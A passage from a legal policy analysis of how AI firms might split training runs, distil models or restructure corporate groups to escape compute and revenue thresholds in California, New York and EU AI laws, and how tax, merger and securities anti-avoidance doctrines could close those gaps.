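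A control test can also reach too far. If an investment fund controls both a supermarket chain with $600 million in revenue and a small AI lab, the two are under common control. If the lab trained a frontier model, it would therefore be a large frontier developer in California because of the supermarkets' revenue. This may be tolerable, since the fund could pay for compliance, but it could discourage such funds from buying control of AI start-ups.

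New York will collect some of the facts needed for a control test. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amended act requires a privately held large frontier developer to name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years. From this filing, the state would learn who owns Parent but not which companies Parent has a stake in. TrainCo would have to file only if it were itself a large frontier developer.

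### Whether two runs count as one

California's law counts an affiliate's revenue but not its compute. Suppose first that TrainCo did all the training itself, using 1.05×10^26 FLOP. It would be a frontier developer with $30 million in revenue. Because Parent controls it, the law would add Parent's $620 million, making TrainCo a large frontier developer with all the extra duties. If the law used a 50% ownership test instead, TrainCo would have only the basic duties.

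In the actual arrangement, TrainCo uses 0.8×10^26 FLOP and TuneCo another 0.25×10^26, so the outcome depends on how the statute adds up compute. A model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Parent's lawyers could argue that this sentence describes one developer improving its own model, so TrainCo's and TuneCo's runs should be counted separately. The better reading is probably that the model's total is 1.05×10^26, because the words "the developer applies" cover only the later modifications, and the original run counts without any mention of who carried it out. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* also treats the total as cumulative, though it does not discuss a case with two companies.

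That settles only whether the model is a frontier model. A person is a frontier developer only if they have trained, or begun to train, such a model and "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold. TrainCo used 0.8×10^26 and TuneCo 0.25×10^26, so neither qualifies. On this reading, the statute allows a frontier model to exist without a frontier developer.

This also helps resolve a dispute from before the bill passed. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, argued that a large company could avoid its heavier duties by licensing another firm's base model and customising it. A reader replied that the compute total should include the original training run. The reader is probably right that the original run counts toward the model's total, but the company would probably still avoid the heavier duties, as the newsletter argued,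 because it did not use that compute itself.

Parent gains less from this than it might expect, because its earlier model already makes it a large frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model it deploys, whoever trained the model. Parent therefore owes the report if the total is 1.05×10^26, and avoids it only under the weaker reading of one sentence. A newly formed group with no earlier frontier model could do the same and owe nothing under either reading.

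The requirement that one person must have used the compute protects a student who adjusts a published frontier model on a laptop from becoming a frontier developer. The legislature could keep this protection and still cover the new group by adding the words "together with its affiliates", which it already uses for revenue, to the compute test. Parent, TrainCo and TuneCo would then have used 1.05×10^26 between them.

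New York's law may already have this effect. The New York State Senate copied California's wording on compute and affiliates into its amending bill, but also defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's SB 53 does not define "person". A New York regulator could treat the three companies as a single person that had trained a frontier model, and use their contracts with one another to prove that they acted together.

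In the EU, the Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Under Recital 111, this total includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If the example group worked at a tenth of the scale, its two runs would add up to 1.05×10^25 FLOP and cross the EU's threshold, and Parent would be the provider. For a truly independent modifier, the one-third rule applies instead.

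### Methods that need less training compute

Adding up every operation would not fully solve the problem, because a developer can get more capability from fewer operations. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated how much compute several methods save and proposed adjustments to the thresholds. At the time, the only American threshold in force was in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The table compares their figures with current law.

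| Method | Estimated effect | Their proposal | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training a finished model further | A detectable gain in general ability at about 15% of the original compute | Count it above 15% | The EU, California and New York count it without a minimum, though the two states count only what "the developer" applies |
| Model reuse: training a new model with the help of an old one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if the old one is over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | No adjustment for the saving |
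| Model expansion: adding untrained parts to a trained model and training the result | 20–76% less compute | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth | The compute for both stages counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
| Extra inference: using more compute each time the model answers | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Add the equivalent training compute | Not counted |

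The 15% figure comes from published data on how a language model's errors fall as its training compute grows. Results vary by about 1% from chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2% fall in errors as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. Under the scaling law they used, errors fall with compute raised to the power 0.15, so a 2% fall requires compute to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

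which is an increase of 14.4%. They rounded this up to 15%. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, and they counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's openly published model family, on one website. A minimum would spare nearly all of those modifiers.

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model at the same rate as ordinary training on general text. But Pistillo and Villalobos cite a case in which extra training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks. Reaching 15% is therefore a reasonable sign that a developer has in effect resumed the original training, but smaller modifications can still matter.

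Adopting the minimum now would weaken California's law. A developer could train a model with 0.99×10^26 FLOP, fine-tune it with 14% more and reach 1.13×10^26 without the fine-tuning being counted. The minimum would be more useful between unrelated companies, where a statute could count another firm's original run against a modifier only if the modification exceeded 15% of that run. TuneCo's modification, at 31%, would meet that test even if TuneCo were wholly independent, though it falls short of the EU's one-third. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, so a modification using 15% as much compute would cost about $15 million, far more than a hobbyist would spend.

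Inference is harder to fit into a threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce each token (a word or part of one). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising this to 10^14 could make it perform like a model trained with 10^26. The developer would save about 10^26 operations in training but use about 10^14 more for each token, so the saving would be gone after 10^12 tokens, or a billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A company selling to the public could reach that point quickly, and Pistillo and Villalobos recognise this when they suggest that the method may be uneconomical. A lab that used the model for a few difficult tasks, such as finding flaws in other people's software, would use far less compute overall.

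If the threshold counted inference, the same model could be over it for one customer and under it for another, because customers can often choose how much computing a model spends on an answer. Regulators would also have to watch many more models. Pistillo and Villalobos found that hundreds of models had been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2024, and they estimate that extra inference can replace even more training for mathematics and coding. It seems more practical to leave inference out of the threshold and require developers already covered to test their models at the highest inference setting that they or their customers are likely to use.

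### Distillation

Distillation, or training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is the best-known form of model reuse. The EU excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total, but Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation. The compute used to generate the student's training examples with the teacher should therefore count, though it is usually far less than the compute used to train the teacher.

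Suppose a lab trains a teacher model with 5×10^25 FLOP, then uses it to generate 10^12 tokens of examples at 10^12 FLOP per token, or 10^24 FLOP in total. Training a student model on those examples takes another 2×10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold, although its abilities derive from a teacher trained with five times the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos consider what happens if the lab never releases the teacher, which they call an "incognito" model. In the EU, the lab could argue that the Act covers neither model's systemic risk, because the teacher never reached the market and the student is under the threshold. In California, training a teacher with more than 10^26 operations would bring the lab under the law even if the model stayed unreleased. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the lab would owe no transparency report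 on the product that people buy.

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At Pistillo and Villalobos's compute prices, $5 million buys about 5×10^24 operations. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the definition with California's, which has no distillation clause.

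A legislator who revived the clause could close its gaps. It defined distillation as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and it required the student to be smaller than the teacher. A lab might avoid it by making the student the same size or by using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique, kickstarting, in which a teacher's demonstrations speed up reinforcement learning and the student may outperform the teacher. In one experiment, a kickstarted student needed only about a tenth as many training steps to match a model trained from scratch.

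The clause could also have covered a start-up that trained its model on the public answers of a competitor's product, even though the start-up might not know whether the competitor had used more than 10^26 operations. A narrower clause could cover only models trained on the outputs of a frontier model that the same developer or an affiliate had trained, since that developer knows how much compute the frontier model used and has its test results.

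Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold tenfold for every distilled model, but the evidence for this is weaker. Some of their examples show only that distilled models are smaller than the models they are distilled from, not that they are equally capable with less compute. In the direct comparison they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such reductions. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore cover many distilled models that perform no better than unregulated models trained in the usual way.

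### Products sold in parts

A firm can also split a product. The AI Act exempts a system on its high-risk list if the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. Suppose Parent sells a program that turns CVs into rows of a table, and TuneCo sells another that ranks the rows of any table. Parent could say its program does clerical work, and TuneCo could say its program is a general sorting tool that doesn't process names. But a recruiter who connects the two programs has a system that ranks job applicants.

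Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a split architecture like this would be assessed as a whole. Together, the two programs evaluate people for jobs, so the exemption for procedural tasks would not apply. The guidelines would not be binding, but the EU already has a binding precedent in the Digital Markets Act, which bans the largest online platforms from dividing up services to escape its thresholds.

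Such a rule needs a limit, because almost any office software can work with other software. An employer's e-mail, calendar and ranking tool may all handle the same applicants without being one recruitment system. Legislators could treat components as one system if a supplier, alone or with its affiliates, designs or promotes them for use together. Parent and TuneCo would meet this test if their sales staff showed recruiters how to connect the programs. Unrelated suppliers would not meet it merely because a recruiter combined their products, and the recruiter might then become the provider under Article 25.

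Colorado instead treats a component's supplier as a developer if the supplier intends the component for covered technology. This avoids deciding where one system ends and another begins. But it relies on the supplier's intention, and TuneCo would say it intended only to sort tables. A law could use both approaches, since a supplier may know a lot about how its component is used even when no affiliate supplies the rest of the system.

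### Duties that attach to the whole company

Splitting training runs or distilling a large model into a smaller one can help firms avoid duties because so many duties depend on the compute behind a single model. Under entity-based regulation, the duties apply to a company that does enough advanced AI work and cover everything it develops. The company would have one safety framework, protect all its important model weights and report serious incidents with any of its models. These duties would stay the same if it split a training run or distilled a model that fell below the compute threshold.

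A company-wide test suits some dangers better than a test for each model. Whether an outsider can steal a model's weights depends mostly on the company's security, and the company may keep a dozen models on the same servers. California partly takes this approach by requiring a large frontier developer to write one framework for the whole company. But the framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models, so its scope still depends on the compute test.

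Entity-based duties also make the boundary of the company far more important, because Parent escapes every duty for its most dangerous work if it can put that work in a company that is not an affiliate. Legislators who choose this approach therefore need a strong control test, and should probably count work that one company does at another's request.

They also need a measure of size. California uses revenue, partly to spare small firms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, records that legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents. Out of Control accepts a practical case for the lighter tier, since compliance is expensive and heavy requirements could protect established firms from competition. But it points out that a model trained with 10^26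 FLOP is no safer when its developer is a lean start-up.

Revenue can also lag far behind a lab's abilities. TrainCo has $30 million in revenue, but its investors have given it $200 million. If it were independent, it could spend most of that on a frontier model and stay in California's lighter tier. A retailer with $600 million in sales that trained the same model would be in the heavier tier at once, even if it had never sold an AI product. Out of Control cites a NAICS Association count of around 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, and predicts that the rule will discourage some of them from building frontier models.

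Spending on computing would track the danger more closely. An early draft of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate later revised, defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, Parent's earlier model cost about $105 million, TrainCo's run $80 million and TuneCo's $25 million, for a group total of $210 million. But the draft's definition counted only spending on frontier models and did not add affiliates' spending. A legislator who revived the test should count spending on all general-purpose models and include affiliates' spending, or Parent's group could keep its newer spending out of the total.

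No measure of a company's size would catch a small firm that made a dangerous specialised model cheaply. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, one of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Legislators who prefer entity-based duties can address this with a separate trigger for models that show particular dangerous abilities in tests, whoever makes them. Testing is less certain than counting training operations, and a firm may not know the result until it has trained the model, so such a trigger works better for duties that begin at release than for duties that begin with training.

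According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend any updates to the statute's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It can only advise, because legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Revenue and compute suit both criteria because they appear in accounts and cloud-computing bills. Control over a company like TrainCo may appear only in shareholder agreements and board minutes, which outsiders seldom see.

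## Treating linked steps as one transaction

An aggregation rule measures a group as it stands on a given day, so it can miss an arrangement that takes shape over months. Parent owns 45% of TrainCo today and could own all of it in a year and a half. In the meantime the group takes four steps:

1. Parent forms TrainCo with outside investors, and TrainCo trains the base model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP.
2. TrainCo licenses the base model to TuneCo, which trains it further with 0.25×10^26.
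3. Parent launches the finished model under its own name.
4. After 18 months, Parent can use its option to buy TrainCo back.

Each step is lawful and ordinary. Companies often raise money for subsidiaries, license models, improve them and buy shares. Under California's law, Parent would have been the new model's developer if it had done all the training itself, but because the work was split up, the model probably has no developer. Legal definitions usually describe a single act by a single person, so a firm that spreads the act over several companies and dates may never meet the definition.

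American courts dealt with this problem in tax cases by developing the step-transaction doctrine, under which they judge linked steps as one transaction. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's example of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D but stops at B and C because the direct route would cost more tax. A court may ignore the stops or rearrange them.

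### Court Holding and the apartment building

Minnie Miller and her husband owned a Florida company whose only property was an apartment building. The company and the building's lessees agreed orally on the terms of a sale. When they met on 22 February 1940 to put the agreement in writing, the company's lawyer said the sale could not go ahead because the company would owe a large income tax on it. The next day the company liquidated and transferred the building to the Millers. They sold it to the lessees' sister on almost the same terms, and the $1,000 that the lessees had already paid the company counted towards the price.

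In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Tax Court that a company had made a sale and owed the tax, even though title had passed through its shareholders. Justice Black wrote that every step is relevant, from the first negotiations to the final transfer, and that a seller cannot turn its own sale into someone else's by passing title through that person. Five years later, in *Cumberland Public Service*, the Court treated a similar sale as the shareholders' own because they had negotiated it themselves.

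The outcome of both cases depended on who had made the deal, and a regulator could look for the same evidence about a training run. If Parent had booked the computing time, chosen the data and settled the licence terms before TrainCo existed, the regulator would have a good argument that the run was Parent's.

### Three tests for linking steps

Courts have no agreed test for deciding when steps belong together. The U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987) sets out three:

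- **Binding commitment:** when the parties took the first step, had they legally bound themselves to take the later ones?
- **Interdependence:** would some of the steps have been fruitless without the rest?
- **End result:** were the steps prearranged parts of a single plan, which the parties intended from the outset to reach a particular result?

The binding-commitment test is the narrowest and the end-result test is the broadest. Judge Simpson, who wrote the opinion, regarded the interdependence test as a variation on the end-result test, because a court may have to determine what the parties hoped to achieve before it can decide whether a step mattered on its own.

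Courts choose different tests because they weigh certainty and avoidance differently. Under the binding-commitment test, a judge reads the contracts and ignores intentions, so taxpayers can predict the outcome, but they can also control it by leaving the last step out of the contract. One court objected that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only steps that the parties had to take. According to The Tax Adviser, courts have seldom applied this test. The end-result test is harder to evade, but its outcome is also harder to predict because it depends on what people intended years earlier.

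Two courts reached opposite results on the same facts. A group of McDonald's franchise owners, led by Garb and Stern, wanted to sell their restaurants to the company for cash, while McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. In 1973 the owners accepted shares in a merger, together with a chance to sell them in a public offering planned for two months later. McDonald's postponed the offering, but by October the group had sold nearly all its shares. The Tax Court found that the owners had always meant to sell, but it treated the merger and the sale as separate transactions because nothing had obliged the owners to sell. The Seventh Circuit reversed in 1982. It asked whether the owners would have agreed to the merger without an assurance that they could sell the shares, and answered "certainly no".

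*Penrod* concerned another family of franchise owners, who exchanged 16 Florida restaurants for McDonald's shares in May 1975 and sold 90% of the shares the following January. This time the family won, because the court found from what its members and their staff did and wrote at the time that the family had no plan to sell. Jack Penrod, who led the family's negotiations, had never asked for cash, and the family had passed up its first chance to register the shares for sale. In October 1975 his controller told a bank that Penrod would keep about $2 million of the stock as security for a loan.

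In the Garb and Stern case, the tax commissioner opposed merging the steps, and McDonald's gained from merging them because it could then treat its acquisition of the restaurants as a purchase. In *Penrod*, the commissioner asked for the steps to be merged. An AI statute should therefore specify who may ask for steps to be merged. Otherwise Parent could invoke the rule whenever the combined transaction would carry fewer duties than the separate steps.

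### Why courts do not invent steps

In 1980, the holding company Esmark wanted to dispose of its energy business and buy back about half its own shares. If it had sold the business to Mobil for cash, it would have owed tax on a gain of about $453 million. Instead, Mobil bought 54% of Esmark's shares from the public and swapped them the same day for the energy subsidiary. At the time, a company could exchange a subsidiary for its own shares without paying tax. The court found that tax savings were the main reason for this structure.

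In *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988), Judge Cohen of the U.S. Tax Court rejected the commissioner's attempt to tax Esmark's deal with Mobil as a cash sale to Mobil followed by a share buy-back. Nobody disputed that Esmark had an overall plan, but a plan alone does not justify merging steps. The doctrine combines steps that are meaningless individually, and these steps had real effects, since thousands of people had sold their shares to Mobil and Esmark had shrunk by half. The commissioner's version "does not simply combine steps; it invents new ones". Esmark could have reached its goal by three equally direct routes, and it was free to take the cheapest.

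*Court Holding* is consistent with this limit. The justices disregarded the transfer to the Millers, which left a sale that the company had actually negotiated.

The limit would help Parent. A court could merge the two training runs, because both happened. It could also ignore a TrainCo with no staff and no money, as the Supreme Court ignored the empty company in *Gregory v. Helvering*. But TrainCo has its own engineers, and outside investors own 55% of it. To find that Parent did all the training, a court would have to imagine Parent's staff doing TrainCo's work with money that Parent never spent. Legislators can go further than courts by writing into the statute what the merged steps count as.

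### The tests applied to the example group

Suppose TrainCo's founding agreement obliges it to license its base model to TuneCo, but nothing obliges Parent to launch a product or use its option. The table shows whether each test would link the later steps to TrainCo's formation.

| Later step | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to TuneCo | Linked | Linked, if Parent would not have formed TrainCo without it | Linked, if Parent planned it from the start |
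| Parent's launch | Not linked, because Parent can cancel it | Linked, if the licence and further training had no use except in Parent's product | Linked, if Parent planned it from the start |
| Buy-back of TrainCo | Not linked, because Parent can let the option lapse | Unclear | Linked, if Parent always meant to buy |

The tests differ most on the buy-back. An option gives Parent the right to buy but no duty to do so, so under the binding-commitment test the buy-back is a separate event. Under the end-result test, a regulator would look for signs that Parent always meant to buy, such as a forecast that included all of TrainCo's profits from the third year on.

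The interdependence test could support either treating the steps as one transaction or keeping them separate. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* summarises a 2010 case in which the Trust for Public Land held options on three parcels of land. The Tax Court kept the purchases separate because the trust could exercise any one option without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided. Similarly, TrainCo's work makes sense whether or not Parent ever buys it back, which favours keeping the steps separate. But the Seventh Circuit's question favours combining them if Parent's board would never have given up 55% of TrainCo without a right to recover it.

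If a court linked the buy-back to the formation, it could treat the investors' ownership as an intermediate step and Parent as the owner throughout. Parent would then meet even a 50% ownership test from the beginning. Parent's lawyers cannot tell in advance which test a court would use to decide whether the steps are linked, which is a good reason for an AI statute to include its own.

### The merger rule on avoidance devices

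Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities and wait for a review before closing. Under Rule 801.90, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), officials disregard any transaction or device that a firm uses to avoid this duty and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

The British builder Beazer used a structure much like Parent's. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, just under the $15 million notification threshold. It then formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more. No partner held 50%, so the partnership had no parent under the rules, and it was too new to count as large. But Beazer had already agreed on terms for taking over the institutions' shares. Beazer paid $760,000 to settle the case,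 according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

The law firm HSF Kramer argues for a narrow reading of the rule, but even that reading could cover some buy-backs. In its example, two firms each take 49% of a new company and give 2% to an outsider so that they need not notify. HSF Kramer thinks this is lawful if the outsider is there to stay, but that officials could invoke the rule if the two firms had arranged to acquire the 2% later.

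In 2016, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical business to Canon on its books by 31 March, before a merger review could be completed. It sold all the business's voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon one non-voting share and a set of options for about $6 billion. Canon exercised the options in December, after the review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that Canon had really bought the business in March. The company in the middle was to receive a fixed fee however the business performed, so it had no stake in the result. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

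The terms of Parent's option matter for the same reason. If Parent can buy TrainCo back at a fixed price, the investors gain nothing when TrainCo does well, and their ownership begins to look like a loan. If Parent must pay market value, the investors are owners in the ordinary sense.

The FTC's staff apply the rule by asking only whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the notification. Toshiba had an honest reason for wanting the money quickly, but it could only get it that way by delaying the review. A structure that saves tax for reasons unconnected with the notification is not an avoidance device, even if it also delays the notification.

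An official could ask this question about each feature of Parent's arrangement. Parent could have raised $200 million for a TrainCo that trained past the threshold, so the funding doesn't depend on avoiding any duty. The funding also doesn't explain why TrainCo stopped at 0.8×10^26 FLOP and left the rest of the training to a sister company.

Officials use Rule 801.90 to decide which transaction to examine, but that transaction must itself require notification. A buyer who stops just short of the notification threshold, even on purpose, does not violate the rule. An AI rule modeled on Rule 801.90 would have the same limit.

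The same limit may protect Nvidia. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) describes a $17 billion deal (HSF Kramer gives the price as $20 billion), announced in December 2025, that let Nvidia use the chip technology of the start-up Groq under a non-exclusive licence. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives joined Nvidia. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects this to be hard to prove, because antitrust law generally looks for a change of control and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control.

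HSF Kramer adds that neither hiring people nor taking a non-exclusive licence requires notification, so doing both doesn't require it either. It accepts that a licence may be exclusive in practice, for example if the licensor dissolves after granting it. British officials could examine Microsoft's similar deal with Inflection because their statute covers the movement of a business's activities. Treating linked steps as one transaction therefore helps only where the definition already covers the combined result.

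### Time windows in securities and tax law

A purpose test requires evidence of motive, while a time window requires only dates. American securities law uses both. A company must normally register a sale of securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but some exemptions depend on the size of the sale, so a company could divide one large offering into several exempt ones. The SEC's integration doctrine allows officials to count them as one.

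The SEC used to weigh five factors:

- whether the offerings were part of a single plan of financing;
- whether they involved the same class of security;
- whether they took place at about the same time;
- whether buyers paid in the same way;
- whether the money served the same general purpose.

From 1982, a company using the main set of private-offering exemptions could avoid this inquiry by leaving six months between offerings. Rule 152, which the SEC published in the Federal Register (2021), replaced the five factors with a general principle and cut the gap to 30 days for most offerings. The SEC wanted a simpler system that would help companies raise money. An association of investors' lawyers had warned that a shorter gap would help fraudsters run Ponzi schemes, and state regulators feared more regulatory arbitrage. However, a company loses the rule's protection if its offerings comply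 technically but are part of a plan to evade registration. The SEC first proposed this condition only for the safe harbours, then extended it to the whole rule.

A 30-day gap would do little in an AI law, because Parent's group would save $6 million a year in duties and TuneCo could easily wait 31 days before it started training. Rule 152's general principle would not help either. When no safe harbour applies, it lets a company keep its offerings separate by showing that each one complies on its own. TrainCo and TuneCo could both pass a test like that, since each run is under 10^26 FLOP. An AI statute should follow the order that one commenter urged on the SEC, which was to decide first whether the offerings were functionally the same, and only then to test them together.

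Section 355(e) of the US tax code has a much longer window and puts the burden of proof on the company. In a spin-off, a parent company gives its shareholders the shares of a subsidiary, normally without anyone owing tax. Congress added section 355(e) in 1997 to tax spin-offs used to prepare for a sale. If buyers acquire at least half of either company within two years before or after the spin-off, the law presumes that the spin-off and the purchase were parts of one plan. Unless the parent proves otherwise, it owes tax on the subsidiary's rise in value.

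Treasury regulations later softened the presumption. A purchase that follows a spin-off now generally counts as part of a plan only if the parties had an agreement, an understanding or substantial negotiations about it, or about a similar purchase, in the two years before the spin-off. The merger authorities have been more lenient still. According to a lawyer's letter from the 1980s that the FTC has published, the agency's merger office often heard of companies that moved assets into a subsidiary before selling the subsidiary, and did not presume that they were avoiding the rules.

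### A model clause

A drafter can combine section 355(e)'s window with the condition that the Treasury added, and then fill the gap that *Esmark* exposed by stating what the merged steps count as:

> Steps by which two or more persons train, modify or release a model are one transaction if they are part of a common plan. The regulator may presume a common plan if each step came within two years of the one before and if, before the first training run ended, one of those persons had an option to buy another, paid for its training or held exclusive rights to its model. The presumption fails if those persons show that each would have acted the same way without the others' steps. A person that directed the plan counts as having carried out the whole transaction.

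Parent has an option over TrainCo and can complete all four steps within 18 months, so the presumption would apply. To rebut it, Parent would have to show that, even without TuneCo or the buy-back, it would have formed TrainCo and TrainCo would have stopped training at 0.8×10^26 FLOP. Parent could cite the $200 million as its reason for forming TrainCo. To explain the stopping point, it would need technical records, such as records showing that the model had stopped improving. If Parent could not show both, it would count as having used 1.05×10^26 FLOP. The investors would have no obligations, because they supplied money without directing anything.

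If a statute already adds affiliates' computing together, this clause is unnecessary for companies that Parent plainly controls. The clause helps when control is in doubt, as it would be if the investors appointed TrainCo's board, or when two unrelated labs agree to train half a model each.

An ordinary acquisition shows why the clause needs more than a time window. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 0.6×10^26 FLOP, finishing in January 2027. A larger lab that has never dealt with it opens talks that autumn, buys it in January 2028, trains the model with another 0.5×10^26 FLOP and releases it. Every step falls within two years of the one before. If timing alone were enough, the regulator could presume that the lab had planned the start-up's run. The lab would have to prove there was no plan, or face penalties for a year in which it had no control over the model. Buyers would offer less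 for start-ups, and some start-ups would struggle to find a buyer.

Under the model clause the presumption would not arise, because the lab had no option, funding or exclusive rights before the run ended. The regulator could still try to prove a plan from emails or contracts. If the law counted affiliates' computing, the model's total would reach 1.1×10^26, and the lab would also have duties from the purchase onwards, but not for the year before.

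The clause would be less clear if the lab had been an early investor. Early investors often hold a right of first refusal, which lets them match another buyer's offer. This right is much weaker than an option, because the owners decide whether to sell and the market sets the price. The statute should say that a right of first refusal doesn't count as an option, or the presumption would cover a large share of start-ups with corporate investors.

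Parent could try to wait out the window. Leaving more than two years between TrainCo's run and TuneCo's would be expensive, since models go out of date quickly. Delaying the buy-back would cost much less, because Parent already chooses most of TrainCo's board and could take a buy-back option that starts after 25 months. The drafter can prevent this by treating Parent as TrainCo's owner from the day it receives the option.

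## Testing a restructuring's effect and purpose

Even if a regulator treats Parent's four steps as one transaction, Parent can argue that it was a normal way to raise money. Many firms form subsidiaries with outside investors, and would do so even if no AI law existed. American tax courts use the economic-substance doctrine to separate ordinary business plans from tax avoidance. They ask how a plan changed the taxpayer's position apart from its taxes, and what purpose the taxpayer had other than lowering them.

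### Two questions and three ways to combine them

The doctrine grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering*, in which the Supreme Court disregarded a company that existed for a few days. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), the Court refused a deduction for interest on loans tied to annuity bonds, because the borrower could gain nothing of substance except the deduction. Lower courts drew two questions from such cases. The objective question is whether a transaction had real economic effects besides the tax benefit, and the subjective question is whether the taxpayer had a business reason for it.

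Courts disagreed about what to do when a transaction passed only one of the two tests. According to the history in *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones, 2025), some appeals courts respected a transaction only if it passed both tests, while others required only one. A third group, including the Ninth Circuit, weighed the two alongside other factors. The approach of requiring only one test goes back at least to *Rice's Toyota World* (1985, listed in The Tax Adviser, 2010), in which the Fourth Circuit would call a transaction a sham only if it had neither a business purpose nor a realistic chance of profit. The Tax Court follows whichever appeals court would hear the appeal, so the same deal could succeed in one state and fail in another.

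In 2004, a Court of Federal Claims judge wrote in *Coltec* that using the economic substance doctrine to override compliance with the tax code would violate the separation of powers. An appeals court vacated her decision, but Wells (2010), in *Economic Substance Doctrine*, counts it among the reasons Congress put the doctrine into a statute.

That statute is section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must now pass two tests:

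- leaving aside any saving in federal income tax, it must make a real difference to the taxpayer's finances;
- the taxpayer must also have had a substantial reason for it besides that saving.

Congress thus chose the stricter side of the split. According to the IRS's *Interim Guidance under the Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2010), the test covers transactions entered into on or after 31 March 2010, and a series of transactions can count as one. A taxpayer who fails the test also owes a penalty of 20% or 40% of the unpaid tax.

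Congress also addressed deals that carry a token chance of profit. A court may count the potential for profit only if the expected profit before tax is substantial compared with the expected tax saving, both in present value. If a deal should earn $1 million and save $50 million in tax, the $1 million is unlikely to count in its favor. According to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026), Congress wanted to stop taxpayers from relying on unlikely profits.

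### When the doctrine is relevant

Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant". Congress did not define "relevant", and courts must decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if the section had never been passed. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) reports that the IRS raised the doctrine sparingly until 2022, when it became more aggressive. Two rulings since then have addressed when the doctrine applies.

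Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, was paying almost $2.5 million in income tax when he decided to set up his own insurance company. He later added a second. His medical businesses deducted the premiums they paid to these companies, and a small insurer can choose to pay tax only on its investment income. Over four years the businesses paid the two companies just over $4.5 million. The businesses also kept buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks, for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. About half of the premiums paid to Patel's insurers went into a reinsurance pool, which returned much of the money to them in less than a year.

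In November 2025, the Tax Court held unanimously that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before it applies the two prongs. Otherwise, Judge Jones reasoned, the word "relevant" would be redundant. She decided relevance by looking at older cases. In the closest, from 1995, a company had bought insurance from an outside insurer, which passed part of the premiums on to the company's own thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda. The Sixth Circuit had treated the subsidiary as essentially a sham. The Tax Court therefore found the doctrine relevant to Patel's arrangement too, and held that the arrangement failed both prongs. Baker McKenzie's *Tax Court holds that relevancy determination is required to apply Section 7701(o)* (2025) notes that the Tax Court set no general standard for transactions without such a close precedent.

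The other ruling concerned Liberty Global, Inc., an American company with a British parent. It owned most of the Belgian telecoms group Telenet through subsidiaries, and it wanted to sell its stake to its parent without paying US tax on a $2.4 billion gain.

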